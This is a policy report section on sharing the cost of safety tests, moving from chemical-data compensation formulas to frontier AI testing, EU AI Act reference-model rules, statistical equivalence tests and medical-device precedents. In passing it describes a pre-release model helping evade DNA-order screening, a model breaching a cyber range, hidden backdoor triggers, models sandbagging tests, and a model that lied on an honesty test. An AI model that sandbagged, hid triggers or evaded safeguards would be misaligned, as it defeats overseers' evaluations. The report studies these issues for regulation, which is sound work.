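- Company 4 deducts items 3 and 4, and receives 14, since 8 − 10 − 12 = −14.

The Shapley value is a form of equal sharing. If one company owns an item, the others reimburse it for all but its own equal share of the cost. The EU's default rule gives much the same result, except that it splits the cost of each item only among the companies that need it. Neither method adjusts for sales, so the Shapley value can be just as hard on a small seller as the EU rule.

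### Why the nucleolus ignores shared data

The second method starts with the idea that no group of companies should pay more than it would spend to produce its missing data without the others. The core is the set of all payment plans that meet this condition. It always includes the plan in which nobody pays anything, and usually many others.

The nucleolus is the plan in the core that makes the smallest saving of any group of companies as large as possible. A group's saving is the difference between what it would spend on its own and what it pays under the plan. In the example, companies 1 and 2 pay 6.5 each, company 3 pays 2.5 and company 4 receives 15.5. Any three of the companies then save 6.5 by cooperating with the fourth. Under the Shapley payments, some groups of three would save only 5.

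Béal and Deschamps (2014), in *On compensation schemes for data sharing within the european REACH legislation*, give a formula for these figures, which is the Shapley formula applied only to items with a single owner. Items 2, 3 and 4 cost 26 in total. The companies split this equally, so each starts with a charge of 6.5, and companies 3 and 4 then deduct the cost of the items they alone own. Nobody pays for item 1 because companies 2 and 3 both own it.

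The reason is price competition. If company 2 charged 3 for item 1, company 3 could offer the same data for 2, and company 2 could then offer it for 1. Since another copy costs nothing to supply, they could keep undercutting each other until the price reached zero.

Dehez and Tellone consider such results unfair. To adapt their argument to the four companies, suppose that company 4 owns all the data, company 3 owns everything except item 1, and companies 1 and 2 own nothing.

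| Company | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays 8 | Pays 1.5 |
| 2 | Pays 8 | Pays 1.5 |
| 3 | Receives 5 | Pays 1.5 |
| 4 | Receives 11 | Receives 4.5 |

Under the nucleolus, company 3 pays as much as the companies with no data, even though its data would cost 26 to replace. Under the Shapley value, it receives 6 less than company 4, which is the cost of the item company 3 lacks.

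### Which idea of fairness does each rule express?

Béal and Deschamps translate the choice between the two methods into principles that a judge or arbitrator could accept or reject.

| Principle | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing the items separately or together gives the same payments | Yes | Yes |
| Companies with the same data pay or receive the same amount | Yes | Yes |
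| No company pays more than the cost of the data it lacks, or receives more than the cost of the data it owns | Yes | Yes |
| If every item has one owner, all companies give up the same amount from their best possible result | Yes | Yes |
| What a company pays for an item it lacks does not depend on how many others own it | Yes | No |
| Removing an item with several owners changes nobody's payment | No | Yes |

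The methods differ only on the last two principles in the table. Béal and Deschamps report that only one rule satisfies both of these along with the first two principles and the requirement that payments add up to zero, and under that rule nobody ever pays anything.

The nucleolus has been linked to the philosopher John Rawls because it does the most for the group of companies that benefits least from cooperation. Here, the "least advantaged" group is the one that saves the least compared with acting on its own. It need not be poor or small, and it may include the company that owns the most data.

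The Shapley value seems the better choice for a compulsory scheme. The core matters most when companies can refuse a bad deal, but REACH requires them to share. The nucleolus would also create a new risk for an originator, which would lose all its compensation for a test if another company had already run the same one. The Shapley value would only reduce that compensation, and it would still leave needless duplication unprofitable. If company 1 spent 4 repeating the test behind item 2, its Shapley payment would fall by only 2.

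The argument for the nucleolus is that buyers shouldn't have to pay for something that competition would have given them for free. This is reasonable if the owners would compete. Béal and Deschamps note that competition law forbids data owners to agree on a price among themselves, but owners who expect to sell to the same few newcomers have little reason to undercut each other.

### What the formulas leave open

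Both methods require agreement on the cost of every item, which Dehez and Tellone call the hardest part. If company 4 persuaded the others that item 4 was worth 20 instead of 12, its Shapley compensation would rise from 14 to 20, and each of the others would pay 2 more. Owners therefore want high valuations and buyers want low ones, as they do without a formula.

Replacement cost can also differ greatly from what the owner spent. The owner recovers only part of its spending if a new technique has made the test much cheaper, and can make a profit if laboratory fees have risen. The American rule for industrial chemicals avoids this by starting from the tester's reasonable actual costs.

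A second limit, which Béal and Deschamps acknowledge, is that their model assumes a fixed set of companies, but one can repeat the calculation when another company joins. If a fifth company with no data joined the original four, it would pay 6.4 under the Shapley value, and each of the others would be 1.6 better off. Company 3, for example, would receive 0.6 instead of paying 1. The EU's refunds to earlier registrants work similarly.

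Repeating the calculation does not settle how much the earlier companies should get for carrying the cost in the meantime, or for the risk that nobody else would join. Fellmeth's model does allow for interest over the years. To set a premium for risk, the companies would have to estimate afterwards how likely a newcomer had seemed when they paid for the tests.

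## Who pays for AI safety tests now, and who can use the results?

To divide the cost of a test, companies have to know what it cost and who has already paid. AI developers run and pay for most safety tests themselves. Governments and philanthropists fund much of the outside testing, and developers pay for some of it. Developers that come later can read many of the results for free, and current laws give them little reason to pay for the rest.

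### From internal tests to public report

OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, along with a public safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The report covers the company's own tests of three dangerous capabilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI systems. OpenAI's rules have two danger thresholds, High and Critical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's conclusion that the model is Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two.

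Some of these internal tests needed material from outside. For one called Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, as Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. The model had to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis.

SecureBio, an outside organisation that specialises in biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, three weeks before its release, and reported its first findings four days later (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). In one test, SecureBio asked the model for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, although previous models had refused them all. On 6 November OpenAI supplied an updated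 version that refused every request, and SecureBio delivered its final report a week later.

From 10 to 13 November, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network (known as a cyber range). According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers had not deliberately left a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model, with its cyber safeguards off, got in on all 12 runs. AISI published this result on 1 December, two weeks after the model's release.

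British taxpayers fund AISI, which has a budget of £66 million a year according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Private testers generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. They almost always work under confidential contracts, so outsiders can rarely see the terms for any one model.

The developer also has a lot of influence over what outsiders test and publish. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, reported in a late 2025 comparison of AI companies that OpenAI had the final say over what its system cards included from outside tests. Google DeepMind paid its outside evaluators for their time. A former researcher at the testing organisation METR says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that testers depend on the goodwill of companies that give them access voluntarily. Like AI developers, drug companies have a reason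 to present their tests favourably, and a follower that relied on a leader's tests would inherit any bias in them.

Followers use outside testers less consistently than the leaders. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside safety tests for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. xAI told the institute it had commissioned some but did not name the testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety tests of the most advanced models, so it would be hard to test every follower as thoroughly as the leaders even if someone offered to pay.

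### What the tests cost

The best public cost figures are for cyber ranges. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These figures cover the use of the model but leave out the five months that AISI and the security company SpecterOps took to design, build and secure the network.

Constantin gives no price for that work, but contracts for other ranges suggest roughly what it might cost. AISI agreed to pay the company Hack the Box £590,500 for a range, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the British government's online register of public contracts. The price included the tasks, a worked solution and an automatic grader for each task, and measurements of how well people perform. A separate notice on Contracts Finder (2025) lists a set of cyber-range scenarios for business networks at £999,600.

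| Item | Cost | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Building a range | £590,500 | Hack the Box's range for AISI, with tasks, graders and human baselines |
| Building scenarios | £999,600 | Attacks on simulated business networks |
| Buying test material | $50,000–100,000 | One unpublished software vulnerability |
| Running a test | $168 | The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy |
| Running the same test on an earlier model | $429 | The median GPT-6 Astra run |

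Building a range therefore costs far more than running each model on it. Even if a pound were worth only a dollar, the Hack the Box contract would pay for about 3,500 runs at $168 each. AISI has used Zero Energy on three OpenAI models, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says AISI expects to test other companies' models in future.

A range can also be useful for followers after it has become too easy for the leading models. AISI's chief executive had expected models to take much longer to break into Zero Energy. The best models now break in every time, so the range can't show which of them is more capable, but it can still show when a follower's model reaches that level. Open-weight models trailed the leaders by six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests, and AISI already runs them on ranges that its experts built.

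Even so, a test with many tasks can be expensive to run. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports on a test with 226 challenges that involve attacking real software and devices. If every attempt cost $168 and testers made ten attempts at each challenge, testing one model would cost about $380,000. Axios reported in July 2026 that larger security tests were becoming too expensive to build because they used so much computing power.

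Dangerous test material also adds to the cost. The testing company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Its chief executive told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying such vulnerabilities for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten of them would cost $500,000 to $1 million before any model was tested. One AI company suggested that its model could find new vulnerabilities on the open internet instead. Irregular takes a related approach. It has models attack current products with no planted flaws, then reports what they find to the affected parties.

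Tests that involve people are harder to price. The Hack the Box contract includes human baselines but doesn't list them separately. Some human results can be reused. SecureBio compares successive models with the same expert score of 21.6% on its virology test, so it doesn't have to recruit new virologists for each comparison. But an uplift study measures how much a particular model helps people, so it has to be repeated to measure the effect of a different model.

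Delay could cost more than all of this. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. If a new model raised revenue of that size by 10%, each week of delay would cost the company about $38 million in sales, unless it could recover them later. In the butylate case, too, the arbitrators charged the follower far more for reaching the market sooner than for its share of the testing costs.

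Developers seem to limit the cost of delay by shortening the tests. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. Several testers may also have to share one connection with a usage limit, so they cannot make up for lost time by running more tests at once. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra, but only seven days after OpenAI supplied updated launch candidates. OpenAI released the model four days after the report. Even if a right to rely on earlier tests saved followers little money, it might therefore give their testers more time for the questions that those tests leave open.

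### What followers get free

Leading developers publish much of the thinking behind their tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks in which twelve companies set out the dangers they look for and what they will do if a model becomes too capable. Nine of the twelve define capability thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry applies when a model gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. A developer that follows them can adopt the same threshold without paying for the research behind it.

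Many AI companies seem to have drawn on earlier companies' safety frameworks. METR finds the same few threats in most of the frameworks: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Experts could have arrived at the same list independently, but every company after the first could read what others had written. METR also notes that Anthropic tested one of its models on LAB-Bench, an open-source biology benchmark (a standard set of tasks) that later companies can use too.

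Followers can also learn from published results. The GPT-6.2 system card shows which tests OpenAI considered relevant, and SecureBio's report describes a failure that followers could look for in their own models. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for an older model. Competitors can see from this how quickly such abilities can improve, but not how their own models would perform.

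Most of the material that stays private would be dangerous to publish or would lose its value as a test if published. Irregular withheld the technical details of the vulnerabilities that GPT-6 Astra found because some might still be present in products that people use. Bio-Probe works only while its 21 results are unpublished, since a model trained on them could reproduce them instead of predicting them. Under AISI's contract with Hack the Box, nobody was supposed to try the tasks on a model whose use is logged, presumably to keep the answers out of training data.

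An AI test can lose its value if a developer trains a model on the questions, even by accident, whereas a drug trial remains good evidence after it is published. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. A law that forced leaders to give their test questions to every follower could therefore make the tests worthless. It would be safer for a neutral body to hold the questions and run each company's model on them, much as AISI does with its ranges.

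Some testing tools are also for sale. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios as well as custom ones. Because the company's business is selling tests, it can spread the cost of a ready-made range over all its customers without a law or an arbitrator. An AI developer, however, may gain more by keeping a good internal test to itself than by selling it to a competitor.

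### Which laws require testing or reporting?

The European Union imposes the clearest duty to test on developers. Article 55 of its AI Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). They must evaluate those models, assess and reduce major risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. These duties took effect in August 2025.

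The Act gives little detail about how to carry out the evaluations. That detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers who sign it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must use up-to-date methods, which can include benchmarks, attempts to break the safeguards, and uplift studies. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, they must also let independent outsiders test the model unless they cannot find any after reasonable efforts, or the model has proved comparably safe.

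*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral among its signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Companies that do not sign must still obey Article 55, but have to show in some other way that they comply.

The EU duty applies to followers as well as leaders, as a market for test data would require. But the threshold is based on the computing used to train a model, which does not directly measure what the model can do. A follower that finds a way to train with less computing could match an older leading model's dangerous abilities and still fall below the threshold. It would then have no duty under Article 55, so it would not need a rival's tests to comply.

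Signatories also have to write a report on each model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. CSET points out that they need to publish only a summary of this report, and only if the model may be riskier than others on the EU market and publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Followers will therefore seldom see a leader's full test file.

American state laws rely more on companies' own rules. California's SB 53 requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Under a clause that METR quotes, the framework must describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks and follow them. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies, argues that both laws leave the content and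 checking of the frameworks to the companies.

A company can then meet the law by promising less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. Gallagher writes that this document is much thinner than the company's voluntary policy and attaches no binding protections to its risk levels. Gallagher also reports that xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a certain test, and a week later released one that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model for writing code. This happened before SB 53 took effect, but it shows how much room a company has to interpret its own promises.

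In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. According to Gallagher, it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. A law that followed this proposal would remove the state duties without replacing them.

None of the duties that CSET, METR and Gallagher describe gives the first developer a period of exclusive use of its test results or makes followers pay for its tests. They also do not establish a general right to rely on a rival's results, although the EU Code makes some allowance for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Followers can therefore use for free whatever the leaders publish, but must otherwise run their own tests or go without.

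### Why followers need a duty to test before they will pay

Pesticide and chemical companies pay for the results of old tests because they cannot sell their products without test data. An AI developer that can legally release a model without a particular test saves nothing by buying a rival's results.

A profit-seeking follower would pay at most the cost of its cheapest alternative to a rival's data, minus what it would still have to spend once it had the data. If a full set of safety tests costs $5 million and a rival's data would replace $3 million of that testing, the follower would still have to spend $2 million testing its own model.

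| Follower's legal position | Cheapest option without the data ($ million) | Remaining cost with the data | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to test | 0 (skip the tests) | 0 | 0 |
| Full tests required for release | 5 (run them all) | 2 | 3 |
| Full tests required, but the expected penalty is $0.5 million | 0.5 (risk the penalty) | 2 | 0 |
| Must follow its own undemanding framework | 0.3 (run a few cheap tests) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

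When the penalty is small, the follower would not run the full tests even if it got the rival's data for free, because its remaining tests would still cost more than the penalty it expects. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In this example, a company that expected to pay that maximum once would lose less than it would spend on thorough tests.

A follower might have other reasons to buy test data, such as avoiding harm to people, avoiding lawsuits, or satisfying a large customer that insists on evidence of safety. But these reasons are weaker when the follower can already copy most of the leaders' precautions from published thresholds and system cards. They also do not produce an agreed list of required tests like the one pesticide followers use to decide what data they need.

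A strict duty would create demand for a leader's data only if regulators accepted those data as evidence about the follower's model. Otherwise the follower would have to run all the tests itself, and the row for full tests would show a remaining cost of $5 million and a price of zero for the leader's data.

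## Can one AI model's safety tests count for another?

A leader's safety tests can count for a follower's AI model only if the two models are alike in the ways that matter for safety. The EU's Code of Practice lets developers skip some checks by comparing a new model with an older one, but this requires so much information about the older model that developers can usually use only their own models for the comparison. Regulators of chemicals and medical devices have decades of experience with products that are similar but not identical, and their record is mixed.

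### What would have to match?

A generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original, so its maker only has to show that the body absorbs it in nearly the same way. An AI model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds, are its closest equivalent to an active ingredient. If two companies run exact copies of an open-weight model with the same settings, a test of what one copy can do also holds for the other.

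Many followers train their own models, with different data and methods. Two such models could each answer 80 of the same 100 virology questions correctly but have as few as 60 correct answers in common, and one may be able to explain a dangerous step that the other gets wrong. The scores also don't measure how either model responds when someone asks for help with an attack.

Two products built on identical weights can carry different risks. One company may filter out dangerous requests that the other lets through. One may connect the model to tools for browsing the web and running code, or give it more computing power to work on each answer. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) can require a developer to update its risk report after changes like these.

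Whether test results carry over also depends on how the model is released and used. If customers can reach a model only through the developer's servers, a test of its safeguards is weak evidence about the same model once anyone can download it and train the safeguards away. An AI system designed for a low-risk use may also fall under stricter rules when someone repurposes it for a high-risk one, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out.

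Safeguard test results may not apply even to another version of the same developer's model. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused to help evade the checks on DNA orders. OpenAI would have missed this fault if it had relied on results from earlier models. SecureBio's result, in turn, no longer held after OpenAI fixed the fault.

Evidence that a model has a dangerous ability seems to carry over better than evidence that it lacks one, at least to a more capable model from the same developer. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into AISI's Zero Energy network. A regulator that knew only the older model's result would have been right to worry about the newer one, but it could not have used an older model's failure to break in as evidence that the newer one was safe.

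### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

The Code of Practice allows a developer to do less outside testing and reporting if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Code calls the safe reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a new model might qualify on the risk of biological weapons but not on the risk of cyberattacks.

To serve as a reference, the earlier model must meet three conditions in the Code:

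- It was on the market before the safety chapter came out, or its developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office (the EU's AI regulator) a report.
- The company making the comparison has "sufficient visibility" into the model's design, abilities, tendencies, tools and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

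The developer must then identify the new model's risks and conclude that it does not reasonably foresee any materially different way the harm could happen. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on up-to-date "light-weight" benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a small gain that doesn't materially increase the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially. If it is unsure about the scores or either model's characteristics, it must leave a wide enough safety margin.

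These conditions are stricter than a comparison of benchmark scores. A follower whose model matched the reference on every one but had weaker safeguards would not qualify if the weakness could materially increase the risk.

| Normal duty | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| Have qualified outsiders test the model as part of the full risk assessment | Does not apply |
| Give outside testers free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Does not apply |
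| Update the risk report every six months for the company's most capable models | Does not apply if the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified |
| Publish a summary of the risk report where this is needed to assess or reduce risks | Does not apply |

The developer must still identify the model's risks, run its own tests and send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison. The rule mainly lets the developer skip having outsiders test its model. A generic drug company is excused from much more, because it can skip the clinical trials.

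Outside tests may be the wrong ones to skip. SecureBio found that a safeguard was missing from GPT-6.2 Astra, which was probably too capable to qualify as similar to its predecessor. A cheaper or smaller model with the same kind of fault might qualify, and if it skipped outside tests, the developer's own tests would have to catch the fault.

A reference model can also lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable. The developer of the newer model then has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. Meanwhile, the developer must keep its model's risks acceptable, but it may have little outside evidence about them.

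### Why the rule rarely helps followers

The Code assumes that a developer has enough visibility into its own models. It assumes the same for another company's model only if the developer has all the information, including the weights, needed for a full risk assessment of that model. A follower could try to show enough visibility in another way, but it would have to allow for what it did not know.

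Leading developers keep their best models' weights secret, and the Code requires its signatories to protect unreleased weights from theft. A published system card is no substitute for them, because it may report that a model refused every dangerous request in a test without revealing how the developer trained it to do so.

Open-weight models are a partial exception because any company can download and study them. Even an open-weight model whose developer never signed the Code could serve as a reference if it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 and nothing else suggests that its risks are unacceptable. But such a model is now of little use to a company close behind the leaders, because that company's new model would score higher.

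Drug regulators avoid this problem by relying on the originator's file without showing it to the follower. The AI Office also receives confidential risk reports from several developers. But the Code requires the company making the comparison to have visibility into the reference model, so the AI Office's knowledge of both models is not enough. A rule that let the AI Office make the comparison would be closer to the drug precedent, although the Office would need much more technical detail than a bioequivalence study requires.

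The Code also lets a developer compare its model with another company's. A developer doesn't have to follow the Code's rules for protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. This is presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it. To use this exemption, the developer has to know what the downloadable model can do but not how its safeguards work.

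Signatories must also consider similar models from other companies when they list possible risks, and a serious incident involving one of these models can be a reason to update their own risk report. For this purpose, public information alone can be enough to establish that a model is similar. The Code therefore makes it easier to use a competitor's model as evidence of danger than as evidence of safety.

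### Companies that modify someone else's model

A follower can also fine-tune another developer's open-weight model, which means training it further. The new model may be very close to the original, but the follower has changed the weights.

In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) sets different criteria for when a changed model counts as new, depending on who changed it. Anything a developer does to its own model after the start of the main training run counts as work on the same model. The developer must keep assessing the model's risks, but doesn't have to treat each version as a new product.

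A different company that modifies the model takes on the legal duties of a model developer only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risks. As a rough guide, the Commission treats a modification as significant if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

Suppose a leader trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and a follower uses 1 × 10²⁵ to modify it. The threshold is 2 × 10²⁵, so the follower falls below it. But if the follower cannot find out or estimate how much computing the leader used, a default threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ applies to models in the AI Act's highest risk class. The same modification is about three times that threshold. By keeping this figure secret, a leader can make things harder for companies that modify its model.

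A company whose changes to a model in that class exceed the threshold must meet all the duties for such models, including testing. The Commission's reason is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. For less risky models, the company only has to document its changes.

Below the threshold, responsibility seems to stay with the original developer. The law firm Orrick reads the guidelines this way in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), with a possible exception for a company that sells the modified model under its own name. A company that makes a smaller change can therefore often benefit from the original developer's tests without paying for or repeating them. This is close to free reliance, though the guidelines don't call it that.

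The computing power used for further training is a poor measure of whether the original safeguard tests still hold. Attackers can weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and the Code requires developers to make safeguards robust against such attacks where appropriate. A little training aimed at the safeguards could affect them more than a lot of training in translating legal documents. The Commission's underlying criterion, a significant change in risk, is better than its numerical guide in such cases.

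The European Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first, and said it might change its approach. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding and each case needs its own assessment. The Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules since August 2026, so it may soon have to decide how much weight to give a small modification that makes a model much more dangerous.

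### Can a statistical test show that two models are the same?

A regulator with access to both models' weights can check whether they are identical. Without that access, it can compare the models' answers. Most AI models generate text partly at random, so one model may give different answers to the same prompt. The regulator therefore needs many answers to each prompt from each model.

One common method is a permutation test. The testers measure the gap between the two sets of answers, such as the difference in the share that contain dangerous instructions. They then mix the answers, divide them at random into two new sets and measure the gap again. After thousands of repeats, they know how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. If chance rarely does, the models probably differ.

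To show that two models are equivalent, testers must first decide how large a difference they can accept and then show that the real difference is almost certainly smaller, as bioequivalence studies do for drugs. A test that finds no difference is not enough, because the testers may have collected too few answers to detect one.

The choice of limit can decide the result. Suppose testers send 1,000 dangerous requests to each of two models, and the leader's model gives harmful answers to 10 and the follower's to 15. A permutation test would find no clear difference, since chance would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time.

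| How testers measure the difference | Estimate | 90% interval | Acceptable range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra harmful answers per 100 requests | 0.5 | −0.3 to 1.3 | −2 to 2 | Pass |
| Follower's rate as a share of the leader's | 150% | 77% to 292% | 80% to 125% | Fail |

The models are equivalent by the first measure, but by the second, the follower's model might give harmful answers almost three times as often. Both calculations are correct, so a law would have to specify which one to use.

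Rare failures are harder to find. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a follower's model gives dangerous help in one conversation in 10,000 and the leader's never does. If testers run 1,000 tests on each model, they have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures from either. They would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a model's failure rate was below one in 10,000. Yet if the follower's model handled a million such conversations a day, it would give dangerous help in about 100 of them.

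This calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. An attacker can search for unusual prompts that the testers did not try. If someone has trained a model to behave dangerously only in response to a particular phrase, no number of tests without that phrase would reveal the problem. The Code adds that a model may be able to detect that it is being tested and perform worse than it could. A low score on a dangerous-capability test would then make the model look safer than it is.

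Distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's answers, raises the same difficulty. The new model may closely match the original on the kinds of prompts used for training, but that is weak evidence that it will match on other kinds, such as elaborate attempts to get round the safeguards.

Comparing outputs is therefore most useful for showing that two models differ. For instance, it could reveal that a company had changed its model since the last safety tests. Agreement on ordinary prompts is not enough to let a follower skip tests for rare and dangerous behaviour.

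### How chemical regulators judge similarity

Chemical companies have long used read-across, which means inferring one substance's properties from data on another. It appears at least once in about 75% of REACH registration files, according to a presentation by an ECHA scientist (Cartlidge 2025, *Grouping and read-across (human health)*).

The company identifies the missing information and chooses one or more source chemicals. It then has to explain why the substances should have similar effects. For example, the body might quickly convert both into the same compound. The company must support the explanation with evidence, such as measurements of how fast the conversion happens.

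ECHA assesses these arguments with a structured checklist. *Mechanistic read-across comes of age* (2025) describes how assessors first identify the type of argument and then examine a set list of points, such as whether the chemical structures are similar enough and whether the body handles the substances in the same way. Assessors still need expert judgement, because the checklist doesn't turn similarity into a single score.

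ECHA often rejects read-across. *Toward Good Read-Across Practice (GRAP) Guidance* (Ball et al., 2016) examined 524 final decisions from ECHA's checks on registration files. Of these, 107 involved read-across, and ECHA seems to have accepted it in only one or two. The real success rate was probably higher. ECHA closed more than half of its checks without a final decision, perhaps in some cases because the company had a good argument, and it had not checked many other files.

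Companies do better when they ask before testing, by proposing to test one chemical and apply the results to others. Ball and colleagues found 81 testing proposals that involved read-across, and ECHA approved 50 at least in part. Cartlidge reports a later analysis in which about half succeeded. ECHA may still reject the final prediction after approving the plan, since the new results may show that the chemicals are less alike than the company expected.

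Companies still have this problem despite their experience. *Read Across for Toxicological Data Gap Filling* (2026) reports that regulators have turned down a significant proportion of submissions. The consultancy ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Sixth REACH Report on Animal Testing Alternatives* describes cases in which ECHA asked for new experiments because the justifications were weak.

Even a small difference between two chemicals can defeat the argument that tests on one should count for the other. In one group of chemicals that included 2-butene, ECHA's assessors thought that moving a double bond to another place in the molecule might significantly change its toxicity, and the companies had not addressed this. AI developers would find it harder to show that the differences between two models don't matter. Chemists can at least identify the bond that differs, but nobody can yet reliably tell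 from two models' weights which differences matter for safety.

Missing data about the source chemical is another common reason for rejection. Ball and colleagues write that ECHA almost never accepts a reference to data that the company has not included. Buying studies on several related chemicals can be too expensive, so a company with a sound scientific argument may still be rejected because it has no right to use the evidence. Followers in AI have a similar problem with the Code's visibility condition.

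Regulators also accept read-across more readily as evidence of harm than as evidence of safety. If a feature of one chemical damages DNA, another chemical with the same feature may well damage it too. But to show that a chemical is harmless, a company must rule out harmful effects that the source chemical might not have. The same reasoning supports treating dangerous and safe comparison models differently, as the Code does.

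ECHA expects companies to test part of a group directly. For chemicals sold in large volumes, Cartlidge's rule of thumb is that 30% to 50% of the more demanding studies should use the registered substances themselves. For a family of ten AI models, that would mean full tests on three to five of them, with lighter tests to support the argument that the results apply to the others. A developer could do this with small and large versions of its own model. Rival developers would first have to explain why their models belonged in one family.

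### Medical devices and chains of comparison

US medical device law is more lenient toward later products. Under the 510(k) procedure, a company can get a device cleared by showing the FDA that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use and either the same technology or a different technology that is as safe and effective and raises no new kinds of safety questions. The company usually doesn't need a clinical trial. Most of the riskiest devices instead need premarket approval, which requires stronger evidence.

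The FDA accepts most of these comparisons. From 2003 to 2007 it evaluated 13,199 submissions for low-risk and medium-risk devices and cleared 90% of them, according to figures in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?*

The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, so the latest product can be many steps away from any thoroughly tested device. The chain may not include one, because products on sale before the 1976 device law can also serve as predicates.

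*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced such chains for the meshes that surgeons implant to support weak tissue. Eleven meshes each had more than 100 descendants. Two dated from before the 1976 law, including Mersilene Mesh, which had 183 descendants. The FDA's database had no summary of the evidence for six others. The makers of the remaining three reported laboratory tests without details and presented no clinical data. The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, but outsiders could not check the evidence behind the later approvals.

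Similar chains are possible under the AI Code. A model already on the market in July 2025 can serve as a reference without the full assessment that the Code requires of newer models. The Code also does not expressly stop a similarly safe model from becoming the reference for the next one. If a developer treated a one-point increase in a dangerous-capability score as negligible each time, the score could rise from 50 to 60 over ten successive models, each compared with the one before. Each developer must assess its own model, which should catch some of this drift. A safer rule would require every comparison to use a fully tested model as the reference, much as generic companies compare their products with the original drug.

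Recall figures don't settle whether 510(k) is too lax. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* reports that 80 of 113 US recalls for the most serious risks from 2005 to 2009 were of devices the FDA had cleared through 510(k). But far more devices go through 510(k) than through premarket approval, so it would account for many recalls even if it worked well.

Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, took this into account in a study of 28,556 devices. Although 97% of the recalled devices had come through 510(k), the risk of recall over time was 2.7 times as high for devices with premarket approval, and the risk of the most serious recalls was 7.3 times as high. Devices that need premarket approval are more dangerous to begin with, so this doesn't show that comparison is safer than testing.

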